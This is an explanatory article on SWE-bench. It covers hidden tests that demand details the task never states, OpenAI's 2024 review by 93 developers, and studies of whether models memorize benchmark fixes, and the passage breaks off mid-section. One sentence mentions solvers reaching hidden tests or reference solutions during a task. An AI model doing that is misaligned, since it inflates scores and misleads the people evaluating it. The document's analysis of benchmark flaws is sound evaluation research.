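# Underspecified coding tasks whose hidden tests require unstated implementation details

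## How hidden tests grade a coding task, and when the task does not say enough

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark in which a language model receives a real software project and a report of a problem, and has to fix the problem by changing the code. The change counts as a fix if it passes automated tests that the model never sees. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark with 2,294 tasks, of which Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96%. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged fair in 2024, had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

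Some of these tasks are *underspecified*, meaning that the hidden tests require a detail that the report and the code together do not settle. The detail may be the name of a function, a file path or the exact wording of an error message. A programmer can repair the reported fault and still fail the tests. When a model passes, that raises the question of where it got the detail.

### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

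Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a site where each project has a *repository* holding its files and their history. Users report bugs and request features by opening an *issue*, usually a few paragraphs of text. Someone with a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits. The project's maintainers discuss it and merge it into the code if they approve. Careful contributors include tests, short programs that call the changed code and check the result.

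Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django and Matplotlib. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue (linked by a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and edited test files. They split each pull request into a *test patch*, which contains the edits to files with a word like "test" in their path, and a *gold patch*, which contains the remaining edits and serves as the human-written reference solution. The *task statement* is the text of the issue. They excluded comments written after the pull request's first edits to avoid leaking the solution.

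For each candidate, they ran the tests twice, once on the old code and once with the gold patch applied. Tests that fail on the old code and pass with the patch are *fail-to-pass* tests, and they discarded any candidate without at least one. Tests that pass both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which check that existing behavior still works. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

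The solver may be a bare model or an agent, meaning a model that can run commands and read the results over many turns. It gets the task statement and the repository as it stood just before the fix. In the median task, the statement is 140 words long and the repository has almost 400,000 lines of code. The solver does not get the tests or the gold patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) points out that it does not get the discussion under the pull request either.

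A grading script restores the repository to its starting state, applies the test patch, then applies the solver's patch and runs the tests. The solver resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, with no partial credit. A test that does not run counts as a failure. The *resolve rate* is the share of tasks that a solver resolves.

### Why a test for one fix can reject another

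Jimenez and colleagues consider it a strength of their tasks that a model may write a solution quite unlike the original. But the tests come from the same pull request as the original solution. The contributor wrote them to show that this code worked, and had no reason to ask whether a different fix would pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, traces overly strict tests to this origin. It adds that maintainers and contributors often have long discussions, so the issue, the merged code and the tests do not always match. A name or a message may be decided only in that discussion, after the user has filed the issue.

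A test can check a patch only through the functions it imports and calls, the objects it creates, and the values it compares. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study of how much information a benchmark should give its solvers, explains that if the original author made up a name for a new function and the test calls that function, the solver must use the same name to pass, even though that name could have been almost anything. Names the tests don't use are up to the solver, which can call an internal helper anything or do without one.

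SWE-bench removed tasks if the log of the first test run showed either of two errors that Python raises when code refers to a name that does not exist. It did so on the grounds that naming is usually arbitrary and even a human developer might find such a task impossible. Some of these tasks still passed the filter. In one that reached SWE-bench Verified, a user wants a diagram-drawing tool in the Pylint project to read Python's type hints. The tests import a new function, `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and OpenAI reports that many valid solutions fail on that import.

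A filter for missing names also does not catch tests that require arbitrary values. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a Django task in which a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code returns exactly the string `"0-0-0"`. A fix that follows the existing code, which returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

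### A definition of the defect

Let *F* be the set of reasonable correct fixes, given the task statement and the repository, and let *A* be the set of patches that the tests accept. The tests are *overspecified* when *F* is not contained in *A*:

*F* ⊄ *A*, that is, at least one reasonable correct fix fails.

A task has this fault if its tests reject even one correct fix, and a single line in one test can cause that. Tests can also have the separate fault of accepting wrong patches, which makes scores too high. One task can have both faults.

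Aggarwal and Hu use a thought experiment to decide which fixes count as "reasonable". They imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the statement, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and ask whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass. Contrived fixes do not count, and neither do fixes that ignore part of the statement or that patch only the reported example and leave the same bug in closely related inputs. If a reasonable alternative fails, the test is overspecified, even when most developers would have made the original author's choice. Solvers may therefore pass an overspecified test quite often when the choice it requires is the popular one.

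The same defect has a description in terms of behaviour. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, a method for re-checking patches that have already passed, write *B(T)* for the behaviour that the tests assert and *B(G)* for the behaviour of the code with the gold patch in place. *B(P)* is the behaviour that the task requires, either in so many words or by implication from the statement and the repository's documented behaviour. In a well-formed task

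*B(T)* ⊆ *B(P)* ⊆ *B(G)*.

The tests check only required behaviour, and the gold patch does everything required plus some incidental things. Overspecified tests break the first inclusion by checking behaviour the task doesn't require. (The order looks reversed next to *F* and *A* because the more behaviour a test asserts, the fewer patches it accepts.) The problem comes from the gold patch's incidental behaviour, *B(G)* minus *B(P)*. For example, if a task requires a string but doesn't specify its text, the gold patch still has to choose some text, and a test that copies its output requires every other solution to match that choice.

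Yao and colleagues also observe that implied requirements depend on the reader. People who write a task leave out what they expect anyone to know, which does no harm when the reader shares their background. A reader with a different background may have no way of learning that the requirement exists. Determining *F* therefore takes judgment, and requires looking at the code as well as the issue. For its July 2026 review, OpenAI gave its auditing agents access to each repository so that they could distinguish true underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code and conventions resolve.

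"Underspecified task" and "overspecified test" both describe a test that requires a detail the task statement leaves out. A benchmark's maintainers can fix this by adding the detail to the statement or by loosening the test. An issue can leave many choices open without causing this problem, as long as no test depends on how the solver makes them.

### Hidden instances and hidden requirements

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, audits CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents add interacting features to existing projects. The paper's rule is that a benchmark may still hide its test *instances* but should publish its *requirements*. If a specification calls for correct handling of all valid JSON, a common text format for data, then a valid JSON file that the solver has never seen is a fair test. If the specification calls for support of JSON and CSV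 but the tests also require YAML, a third format, the solver is missing a requirement. Similarly, an instruction to log an error does not justify a test that accepts only one exact, unpublished sentence.

Both of these happen. Du and colleagues found the YAML problem in a CooperBench task built on the Python library Outlines. In a task built on Click, a library for command-line programs, the public text required error handling, but the tests required the words "Editing failed".

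Other cases are harder to classify. Another feature in the same Outlines task removed filters from a register, but its description did not specify what should happen if the filter was never there. The hidden tests required the call to succeed without an error, although raising one would have been just as sensible. This could be called either an unseen instance of a stated requirement or an unstated requirement. Du and colleagues kept a separate category for such ambiguities, where several behaviours fit the public text but the tests accept only one. Under the definition above, the tests are overspecified here too, if raising an error is a reasonable behaviour.

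### Four degrees of recoverability

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* ranks the details a task requires by how hard it would be for a competent engineer to obtain them without seeing the reference solution. The easiest are stated in the issue. Next are details that the issue omits but that an engineer can find by searching the repository. Harder still are details that do not exist yet, but that the repository's conventions constrain strongly enough for an engineer to guess. The hardest are the original author's free choices, which cannot be determined from the issue or the code.

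An invented example has all four. A small Python library for bus timetables already has the functions `first_departure` and `next_departure`. A user opens this issue: "`next_departure` crashes after the last bus of the day. It should return `None`, and the web page should show the usual no-service notice. A function for the day's last bus would be handy too." A contributor opens a pull request that does all of this, and its tests require the following.

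| Degree | What the tests require | Where a solver could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the issue | `next_departure` returns `None` after the last bus | The issue gives the value |
| Findable in the repository | The page shows "No further buses today" | An existing file of messages contains the sentence |
| Constrained by convention | The new function has the name `last_departure` | The two existing functions set the pattern |
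| Freely chosen by the author | A helper named `service_over` exists in a new file, `hours.py` | Neither the issue nor the code points to it |

A developer who writes the closing-time check straight into `next_departure`, with no helper, has done everything the user wanted. The patch still fails because the tests try to import `service_over`, which doesn't exist. If all the tests are in one file, the failed import stops Python from loading it, so even the test for `None` counts as a failure. The grade therefore depends on a helper that hardly matters to the software. The scale measures how recoverable a detail is, not how important it is.

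A solver has no grounds to complain about the `None` value or the notice. The name `last_departure` is harder to classify, because somebody might defend `final_departure`. Aggarwal and Hu treat a detail as fair when the existing pattern leaves only one reasonable choice, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether it does here.

Details are also easy to misjudge from the issue text alone. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* used a language model to rate details in tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from 2025. It also tested whether the model could tell which of 31 names were already in the repository and which were new. The model got 18 right without repository search results and all 31 with them. A free choice can still be guessable. `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and OpenAI concedes that some models might think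 to write one.

According to Aggarwal and Hu, a solver that passes such a test has guessed the detail, inferred it from the repository or recalled it from training. It may also have reached the answer some other way while working. The disputed claim is that when a model often passes tasks with freely chosen details, luck and inference become poor explanations, which leaves *memorization* (reproducing a specific fix, test or repository detail from training data) or *test access* (reaching the hidden tests or the reference solution during the task). OpenAI argued for memorization in February 2026, after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. It wrote that models that saw a problem in training have the additional information needed to pass the underspecified tests.

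## The 2024 review of SWE-bench by 93 developers

A user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, noticed that one of its functions accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it. In a report a few lines long, the user linked to the line where the function accepts the argument and to a later line that uses the fixed value `copy=False` instead, then asked whether they were missing something. This report became the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520.

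A developer could treat the fixed value as a mistake and make the function respect the user's choice, or treat it as deliberate and drop the argument, which would then serve no purpose. The maintainers decided to phase the argument out. The hidden test calls the function with `copy=True` and passes only if the code issues a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard notice that a feature is being phased out. The warning must read "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a second sentence about version 0.24. A developer who makes the argument work fails this test, and so does one who phases it out in different words. According to OpenAI, the task is nearly impossible because the wording came from a discussion under the pull request, which the solver cannot see.

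OpenAI published this example in August 2024 to explain why it had asked 93 software developers to check SWE-bench by hand. The company had a procedure, called the Preparedness Framework, for tracking whether its models were becoming dangerous. It used SWE-bench in that procedure as one measure of how well a model can act on its own, so a score that was too low could hide a risk.

### What the developers had to judge

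OpenAI randomly selected 1,699 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. All 93 developers had experience with Python and had to pass an entrance test, which OpenAI's engineers built from 50 tasks they had carefully labelled. The developers did not necessarily know the 12 projects, but they had time to learn each codebase. Three developers independently labelled each task.

*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating such reviews, estimates that this one took 2,265 hours and cost more than $170,000. The estimate includes a fourth person per task, a moderator, who does not appear in OpenAI's account. With three people per task, at the same 20 minutes each and $75 an hour, the total is about 1,700 hours and $127,000.

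The developers filled in a form, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. They first familiarized themselves with the original pull request and the relevant code. Then they rated the issue text, imagining themselves as experienced engineers who have the codebase but cannot ask anyone for clarification. They were told not to follow external links or read the comments below the issue, because a solver gets neither. Next, they studied the gold patch and the test patch and rated the tests. They had to explain each rating in writing.

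| Label | The issue text | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes clear what a successful solution requires | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Leaves some blanks, but has a sensible interpretation | Cover most correct solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Is vague, so that it is unclear what success would look like | Work, but may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Is almost impossible to understand without more information | Are too narrow or too broad, or look for something else |

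Labels 2 and 3 count as severe. On the form, scikit-learn-14520 is the example of both a 2 for the issue and a 3 for the tests. By contrast, one developer gave a 0 on both scales to a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The issue shows a formula that crashes a function called `kernS`, and the test checks that `kernS` now handles this formula correctly.

For the second scale, OpenAI asked the developers to look for "narrow details that would unfairly penalize a new solution that is otherwise correct". It said the most common problems arise when tests rely on "a new function, variable name, or error message" that the gold patch introduced and that the issue either doesn't mention or states differently.

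These instructions contain two standards that sometimes conflict. On the form, the developers answer whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. But shortly before that question, they read that the setup works only if the tests rely on no detail missing from the issue description. Some missing details are easy to find in the repository, like the no-service notice in the bus timetable example. A test that requires such a detail is fair by the first standard but unfair by the second.

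Project conventions raise the same difficulty. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper that reuses the developers' labels, describes a Django task to deprecate a template filter, `length_is`. The request is clear, but the developers faulted the test for checking the exact text of the warning. Other deprecation tests in Django also check exact text, so a solver could learn from them that the wording will matter, but not what it should be.

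In the last part of the form, the developers rated difficulty by estimating how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours learning the codebase. They chose one of four ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. They could also report any other serious problem, such as tests that are easy to game.

### One flag was enough to remove a task

OpenAI combined the three developers' labels by taking the most severe one. It kept a task only if all three gave both the issue and the tests a 0 or a 1, and none reported another major problem.

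This rule multiplies false alarms. Suppose that each developer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others. A sound task then survives only if all three leave it alone, so the share of sound tasks lost is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%.

If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, a majority vote among three developers would discard only 2.8% of them. Discarding a task after any single flag would remove more, partly because each developer rated both the issue and the tests. With a 10% false alarm rate on each rating, and all errors independent, that rule would discard 47% of sound tasks.

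In return, the rule lets fewer defects through. If each developer overlooks 40% of the real defects, all three overlook only 6.4% of them, whereas a majority vote would miss 35%. OpenAI accepted that the filter probably removed some sound tasks because it wanted confidence in those that remained. The 6.4% figure assumes that developers overlook defects independently, but some defects are hard for everyone to notice.

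### Two thirds of the tasks removed

At least one developer flagged the task statement in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. These flags and the other reported problems removed 68.3% of the sample, leaving about 539 tasks. From these, OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many as possible of those that would take over an hour and picking the rest at random.

Reviewers flagged the problem statement in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. All removals together made up only 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31% must have had both flags. At least four in five tasks with a flagged statement therefore also had flagged tests, as one would expect if the two scales often picked up the same defect. Tasks with flagged tests were less likely to have a flagged statement as well, and up to 30% of all tasks had flagged tests only.

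Tasks with longer fixes passed the review less often. The developers estimated that 22.2% of the sample, or about 377 tasks, would take more than an hour. SWE-bench Verified contains 45 of these. If OpenAI kept every task that passed, as its description suggests, about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with 37% of the others. Among tasks on which all three developers agreed, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that the gold patch, which is the original fix, averaged 78 lines when they faulted the tests and 14 when they accepted them. A contributor who writes more code makes more implementation choices that the task leaves open, so the accompanying tests can require more of them.

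The review therefore changed the kinds of issues in the benchmark as well as its fairness. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that the review favoured clearly written issues with well-defined solutions and excluded some that a solver might have managed with more context.

### GPT-4o's score doubled

To measure the review's effect, OpenAI ran its model GPT-4o with several open-source *scaffolds*, programs that give a model tools and organize its work. The best was Agentless, a fixed procedure in which the model first locates the faulty code and then rewrites it (Xia, Deng and colleagues, *Agentless*, 2024). With it, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

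The new set has fewer long tasks, which makes it somewhat easier, so a higher score does not by itself show that the removed tasks were unfair. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each difficulty band.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a model solves 30% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, so it scores 17.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both. If the benchmark's makers change the mix to nine easy tasks for every hard one, the score rises to 27.5%, but the model's rate on each kind of task stays the same. If instead a third of the easy tasks were impossible and the makers removed them, the model's rate on easy tasks would rise from 30% to 45%.

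Within difficulty bands, scores on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset of 300 simpler tasks, were about the same as on the full benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were higher within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold most of the tasks. The difficulty estimates suited this comparison because, when an issue was too ambiguous to solve, OpenAI let the developers assume that someone had already clarified what the fix should achieve. A ten-minute fix with an impossible test could therefore fall into the easiest band and lower its average score.

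This is good evidence that the review removed tasks that models were failing for the wrong reasons, but it isn't conclusive. The bands are wide, and a review that tends to reject larger fixes probably also rejects the harder tasks within each band. That would raise the band's average even if every rejected task were fair. The time estimates are also rough. Brand and Denain cite a trial by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, in which engineers fixed six tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four of these were estimated to take under 15 minutes and took the engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, although six tasks are too few to show how far off the estimates generally are.

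GPT-4o's two scores also imply that it solved roughly 8% of the tasks that the review removed, assuming that the sample represents SWE-bench and that the 500 tasks represent those that passed. The 31.7% of tasks that passed, solved at a rate of 33.2%, would contribute 10.5 points to a score on the full benchmark. GPT-4o scored 16, so the other 5.5 points must have come from the removed 68.3%. Evidently not all of the removed tasks were impossible. Some of those that GPT-4o solved will be sound tasks that a single developer flagged by mistake. In others, the model may have guessed, inferred or remembered what the tests required, but the scores don't distinguish these possibilities.

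In 2024 such passes attracted little attention. The best system that August resolved 20% of the full benchmark, and bad tasks showed up as failures. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench had been systematically underestimating what models could do. It also warned that models trained on text from the internet were likely to be contaminated, since the tasks come from public GitHub repositories. Underspecified tasks lower the score, while contamination raises it. Removing underspecified tasks doesn't address contamination, because a model can reproduce a memorized fix just as well when the issue is clearly written.

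### A hand count of SWE-bench Lite

Xia and colleagues were sorting tasks by hand at the same time as OpenAI. They compared each issue with its gold patch for all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which consists mainly of bug fixes whose gold patch changes a single file.

In 9.3% of the tasks, the issue did not contain enough information. Some tasks required a specific name for a new function or specific text for an error message, which the issue did not give. In others, the user had proposed two solutions, and only the one the developers later adopted could pass the tests. SWE-bench Lite's filter was said to remove tasks with unstated names and messages, but Xia and colleagues still found some.

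They also looked for issues that gave away the solution. In 4.3% of the tasks the issue contained the exact gold patch, and in another 10% it described every step of the solution in words. A further 4.3% proposed a different solution from the one the developers chose, so a solver that follows the user's advice can fail. After removing the tasks with too little information, the exact patch or misleading advice, they had 252 left.

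The scores hardly changed. Agentless went from 27.3% on the 300 tasks to 28.2% on the 252, and the leading system went from 33.0% to 34.5%. This does not contradict the jump that OpenAI found, because Xia and colleagues removed only 48 tasks, including some whose descriptions gave away the solution as well as some whose descriptions were misleading or incomplete. Agentless had solved 11 of the 48.

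The 9.3% that Xia and colleagues found is far below the 38.3% of statements that OpenAI's developers flagged. SWE-bench Lite has smaller fixes, which leave less to specify. Xia and colleagues also gave each task a single classification, while OpenAI counted every task to which any one of three people objected. The classifications by Xia and colleagues shifted slightly in a later version of their paper, which put the share with too little information at 10% and the share with misleading advice at 5%, leaving 249 tasks.

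### How far the developers agreed

OpenAI released all the labels, which show how much the headline figures depend on the rule of using the most severe label. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* converted each label to a yes or no and kept the tasks on which all three developers agreed. The comparison below sets its counts beside OpenAI's percentages for the 1,699 tasks.

| What the developers flagged | At least one of three | All three |
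|---|---|---|
| The task statement | 38.3% (about 650 tasks) | 3.6% (61 tasks) |
| The tests | 61.1% (about 1,040 tasks) | 18.9% (321 tasks) |

For nine in ten of the flagged statements, at least one of the three developers saw no serious problem. They agreed more often about the tests, perhaps because a reader can point to a message that a test requires but the task doesn't state, whereas vagueness is a matter of degree. The 68.3% figure is the share of tasks that a deliberately strict filter removed, not the share of SWE-bench tasks with a defect.

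Oliva and colleagues measured agreement on the same labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they rely on a set of labels. The developers' alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.21 or 0.24 for the statements (the paper gives both figures).

Better preparation might not have improved agreement much. In a study by Oliva and colleagues, seven software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience, applied the same scales to 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym. They spent a week studying OpenAI's labels, then seven weeks labelling, and met regularly to discuss disagreements. Their weekly agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 on the statements and from about zero to 0.39 on the tests.

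Their experience suggests that familiarity with a project matters. Agreement on the tests looked best in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and was worst in a week with an unfamiliar project. OpenAI's developers were often unfamiliar with the projects they reviewed. Someone who does not know a project's conventions may flag a detail that any regular contributor would get right, and may also miss a different fix that a regular contributor would find obvious.

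The same scales have since produced much lower figures elsewhere. In *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app projects, a review of 541 candidate tasks excluded 15.5% because of their problem statements and 18.3% because of their tests. The share of tasks flagged depends on how many people review each one and how their labels are combined, so lower figures don't necessarily mean better tasks.

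### Judging fairness by reading

The order of the form may also have made the developers too generous when they rated the issue statements. They opened the pull request first, so they had probably seen the solution before they had to decide whether a stranger could work it out. OpenAI told them to judge by the issue text alone, but a vague sentence seems clearer to someone who already knows what its author wanted. To rate the tests, they did need to see the gold patch, because they could not otherwise tell which details the tests had copied from it.

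The developers had to imagine a correct fix that the tests would reject, and the form did not ask them to write or run one. A severe label means that one of them thought such a fix existed, and a 0 may mean only that they didn't think of one.

In about 660 tasks, all three developers had approved the tests. Two researchers rechecked these tasks for *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* and discarded up to 148 of them, mostly because a test checks for an exact error message that the issue does not contain. Some tasks that passed the review were therefore suspect by OpenAI's own criteria. Brand and Denain, who trust the review on the whole, estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was still flawed. These doubts also affect later projects such as *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which use the review's labels to check automated judges.

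But the second reading also has errors. The researchers say the developers misjudged a task about Django's management commands, which users run from a terminal. Some of these commands responded to a wrong argument with a long technical trace instead of a short usage message. The hidden test expects a line that ends in "argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'", and the issue does not contain this line. The researchers concluded that a solver with a similar message would fail. The three developers who accepted the test still had a good case, because the solver does not have to write the message. It comes from `argparse`, the standard Python library on which Django builds these commands, and a fix that restores the normal error handling prints it automatically.

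The two researchers agreed almost perfectly on what to discard, but they used a simple rule about exact messages. A reader who applies that rule without running the code cannot tell whether the original author invented a message or the software already produces it. Writing a second fix and running the tests on it would have shown which was the case.

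## Naming the file to change from the issue text alone

OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks during training, but reading the tasks could not show how much the models remembered. A more direct test is to withhold the code and ask a model to name the file that needs editing from the issue text alone. Someone who has never seen a project doesn't know how its files are arranged and should struggle to name the right one. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten language models this test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. The best, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

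The prompt contains only the repository's name and the issue text. The model cannot run commands or see a list of files. It explains its reasoning and then gives the path of one file. The answer is correct if it exactly matches the path of any file the gold patch changes.

In one of the issues, a scikit-learn user reports a crash because the class `RidgeClassifierCV` does not recognize the argument `store_cv_values`. The user's example code imports `linear_model`, which is the name of a folder in the library, and the class name suggests what the file might be called. A model could produce the answer `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py` by recalling the fix, by using what it learned about scikit-learn's layout, or by working out the path from the report. For this reason, Liang and colleagues also calculated a filtered score that excludes issues containing a file path or an import statement.

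### Six sets of tasks

Liang and colleagues compared six sets of tasks. They reasoned that a skilled model should do about equally well on comparable tasks, so an unusually high score on one set would suggest memorization. Each average below is the mean of the ten models' scores in the paper's chart.

| Task set | Tasks | o3, all issues | o3, filtered | Ten-model average, all issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
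| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 63% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| Other popular repositories | 245 | 55% | 47% | 50% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 43% | 42% | 34% |
| C# tasks | 75 | 30% | 18% | 25% |

Most of the newer issues date from after SWE-bench was collected. The other popular repositories (Jupyter Notebook, Celery, aiohttp, SciPy, NumPy, PyTorch and pandas) have been public for years and are very likely in the models' training data. Besides o3, the models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Sonnet and 4 Opus.

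The last two sets are poor comparisons. RefactorBench consists of hand-written requests to reorganize code, which average about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 451 for an issue in SWE-bench Verified. Such short requests give a model little information about which file to change, whatever it has memorized. The C# issues are longer than SWE-bench's and come from repositories of similar size, but they concern a different programming language, which has its own conventions for arranging files. The first four sets, all Python issues from well-known projects, are more informative.

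The text of Liang and colleagues' paper doesn't match its chart in two places. The abstract gives accuracy of "up to 53%" on repositories outside SWE-bench, but the chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. The text also gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer issues, while the chart shows 43% to 59%. The numbers in the text probably come from an earlier draft, because the sentence with the second range still uses that draft's name for the set of newer issues.

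### Particular tasks or particular repositories

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models show both instance-specific memorization, which is memory of particular tasks, and repository-bias memorization, which is special familiarity with the 12 projects from which SWE-bench draws its tasks. The difference matters for underspecified tasks because a model that remembers a particular fix may know an arbitrary name in it that general familiarity with Django would not supply.

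Their chart gives little support to repository bias. If the models knew SWE-bench's projects unusually well, they should do better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other popular ones. On average they score 50% on both. Four of the ten models do better on the newer issues, four do better on the outside repositories, and two score the same. o3 scores four points higher on the newer issues before filtering and three points higher after, which is well within chance for sets of this size.

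The evidence for repository bias looked stronger in the earlier draft, where o3's filtered scores were 58% on newer issues and 46% on outside repositories. The later version reports a smaller gap but keeps the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues also cite a drop of up to 47 percentage points on external repositories. That figure matches the fall in o3-mini's score from SWE-bench Verified to the C# tasks, which differ in programming language as well as repositories.

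An experiment in which the agent could see the code gives weak evidence for the opposite view. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from issues filed since January 2024 and ran an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on it. The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from others. The difference is about nine tasks in 216, so it could easily be luck. But SWE-bench's repositories were on average three times as large as the others, which should have made them harder. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that agents have become fitted to those projects.

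The models clearly know a lot about popular projects in general, since they can name the right file half the time without seeing any code. How well known a project is seems to matter a lot. *GraphScent* (Naagarajan, 2026) repeated the test with Google's Gemma 4 models, allowing five guesses per issue. When the issue did not name the file, the largest model found a correct path in 38.7% of tasks from four famous projects, including FastAPI and Requests, but in only 11.1% of tasks from 84 others. The smallest model did so in 8.4% and 3.2% of tasks, respectively. The issues from the 84 projects all date from 2025 or 2026, which may account for some of the difference.

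There is better evidence that the models remember particular tasks. A model that knew only the layout of the repositories should find the right file about as easily for newer issues as for older ones, but o3's score falls from 76% on older issues to 59% on newer ones, and from 70% to 50% after filtering. All ten models drop by at least 14 points.

Liang and colleagues also take the smaller gap between SWE-bench Verified and other SWE-bench tasks as evidence of task-specific memory. They suggest that models have seen more of Verified because developers use it most. But o3's gap of seven points is about what chance could produce between samples of 500 and 200 tasks, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o does better on the other tasks than on Verified. The 2024 reviewers also selected Verified tasks for clear issues, which make the file easier to find.

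This selection exaggerates the gap with newer issues too, since nobody screened those for clarity. A fairer comparison puts the selected and unselected tasks back together. SWE-bench has 500 tasks in Verified and 1,794 outside it, so o3's score on the whole benchmark would be about

(500 × 0.76 + 1,794 × 0.69) / 2,294 = 0.705.

That is 11 or 12 points above its score on the newer issues, instead of 17, with a margin of error of about eight points either way.

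A simple model turns the gap into an estimate of memory. Suppose that o3 always names the right file when it remembers a task, and otherwise succeeds as often as it does on newer issues. If it remembers a share *m* of the older tasks, then

*m* + 0.59(1 − *m*) = 0.705,

which gives *m* ≈ 0.28. On these assumptions, o3 remembers something about more than a quarter of SWE-bench's tasks, and would have named the right file for most of them anyway.

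The estimate could be too low or too high. Some of the newer issues are old enough to appear in the models' training data. If they do, the baseline already includes some memorization and *m* should be higher. If the projects have since moved their files, a model trained on the old layout would do worse on newer issues even if it had memorized no old ones, and *m* should be lower.

The mix of projects may differ as well. Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to *SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper on strengthening the benchmark's tests. Of the 216 newer tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected from SWE-bench's repositories, 85 come from Matplotlib and none from Django. Comparing SWE-bench Verified with a collection of newer issues that had a similar imbalance would mean comparing different projects as well as different years.

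### Rewriting a function and continuing the code

A file path is short, and a model may reach it in several ways, so Liang and colleagues added two tests that ask for code. In *function reproduction*, they remove every function that the gold patch changes from the faulty file, then give the model the issue and what remains of the file. The model must write the missing functions in full without seeing their signatures (the lines that give a function's name and arguments) or any description of what the functions do.

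The researchers measured what percentage of the five-token sequences in a model's code also appear in the human-written solution. For example, a function of 104 tokens contains 100 such sequences, so if 35 appear in the solution, the overlap is 35%. Some overlap is inevitable because programs share many common snippets. The highest overlap for any model was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories.

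The gap again suggests that models remember older code better, but what they remember may not be the fix. A gold patch often changes only a few lines of a long function, so a model that remembers the function from before the fix will score nearly as well as one that remembers the fixed version. Liang and colleagues also compared the models' output with the faulty version, and most of the differences in overlap were below five percentage points. Much of what the models reproduced was therefore already in the repository before the fix.

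*Prefix completion* tests more directly whether a model has memorized the fix. The model sees only the lines before a changed passage, not the issue, and has to continue the code. The researchers compared its continuation with the corrected code, over as many lines as the gold patch changed there. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage word for word. By this measure, the worst affected model had memorized part of the solution in 31.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

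Some of these matches must be guesses. A changed passage can be a single line that any programmer would write next, such as an extra import or a closing `return`, and a task with several changed passages gives the model several chances to match one. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so they have no results from newer or outside tasks to estimate how often models produce such matches by ordinary prediction. The rate for memorized passages could be close to 31.6% or far below it.

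A true match does not have to come from the benchmark either. The projects merged these fixes years ago, so current copies of Django include the corrected lines. Training on a recent copy would expose a model to those lines even if the training data included neither the issue nor SWE-bench. Reproducing them would still be memorization and would help the solver just as much, but keeping benchmark files out of the training data would not prevent it.

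### Two Claude models on three benchmarks

In a second study, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (December 2025), Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name all the files that a fix would probably change. They ran every task twice, once with the issue alone and once with a list of the repository's files but not their contents.

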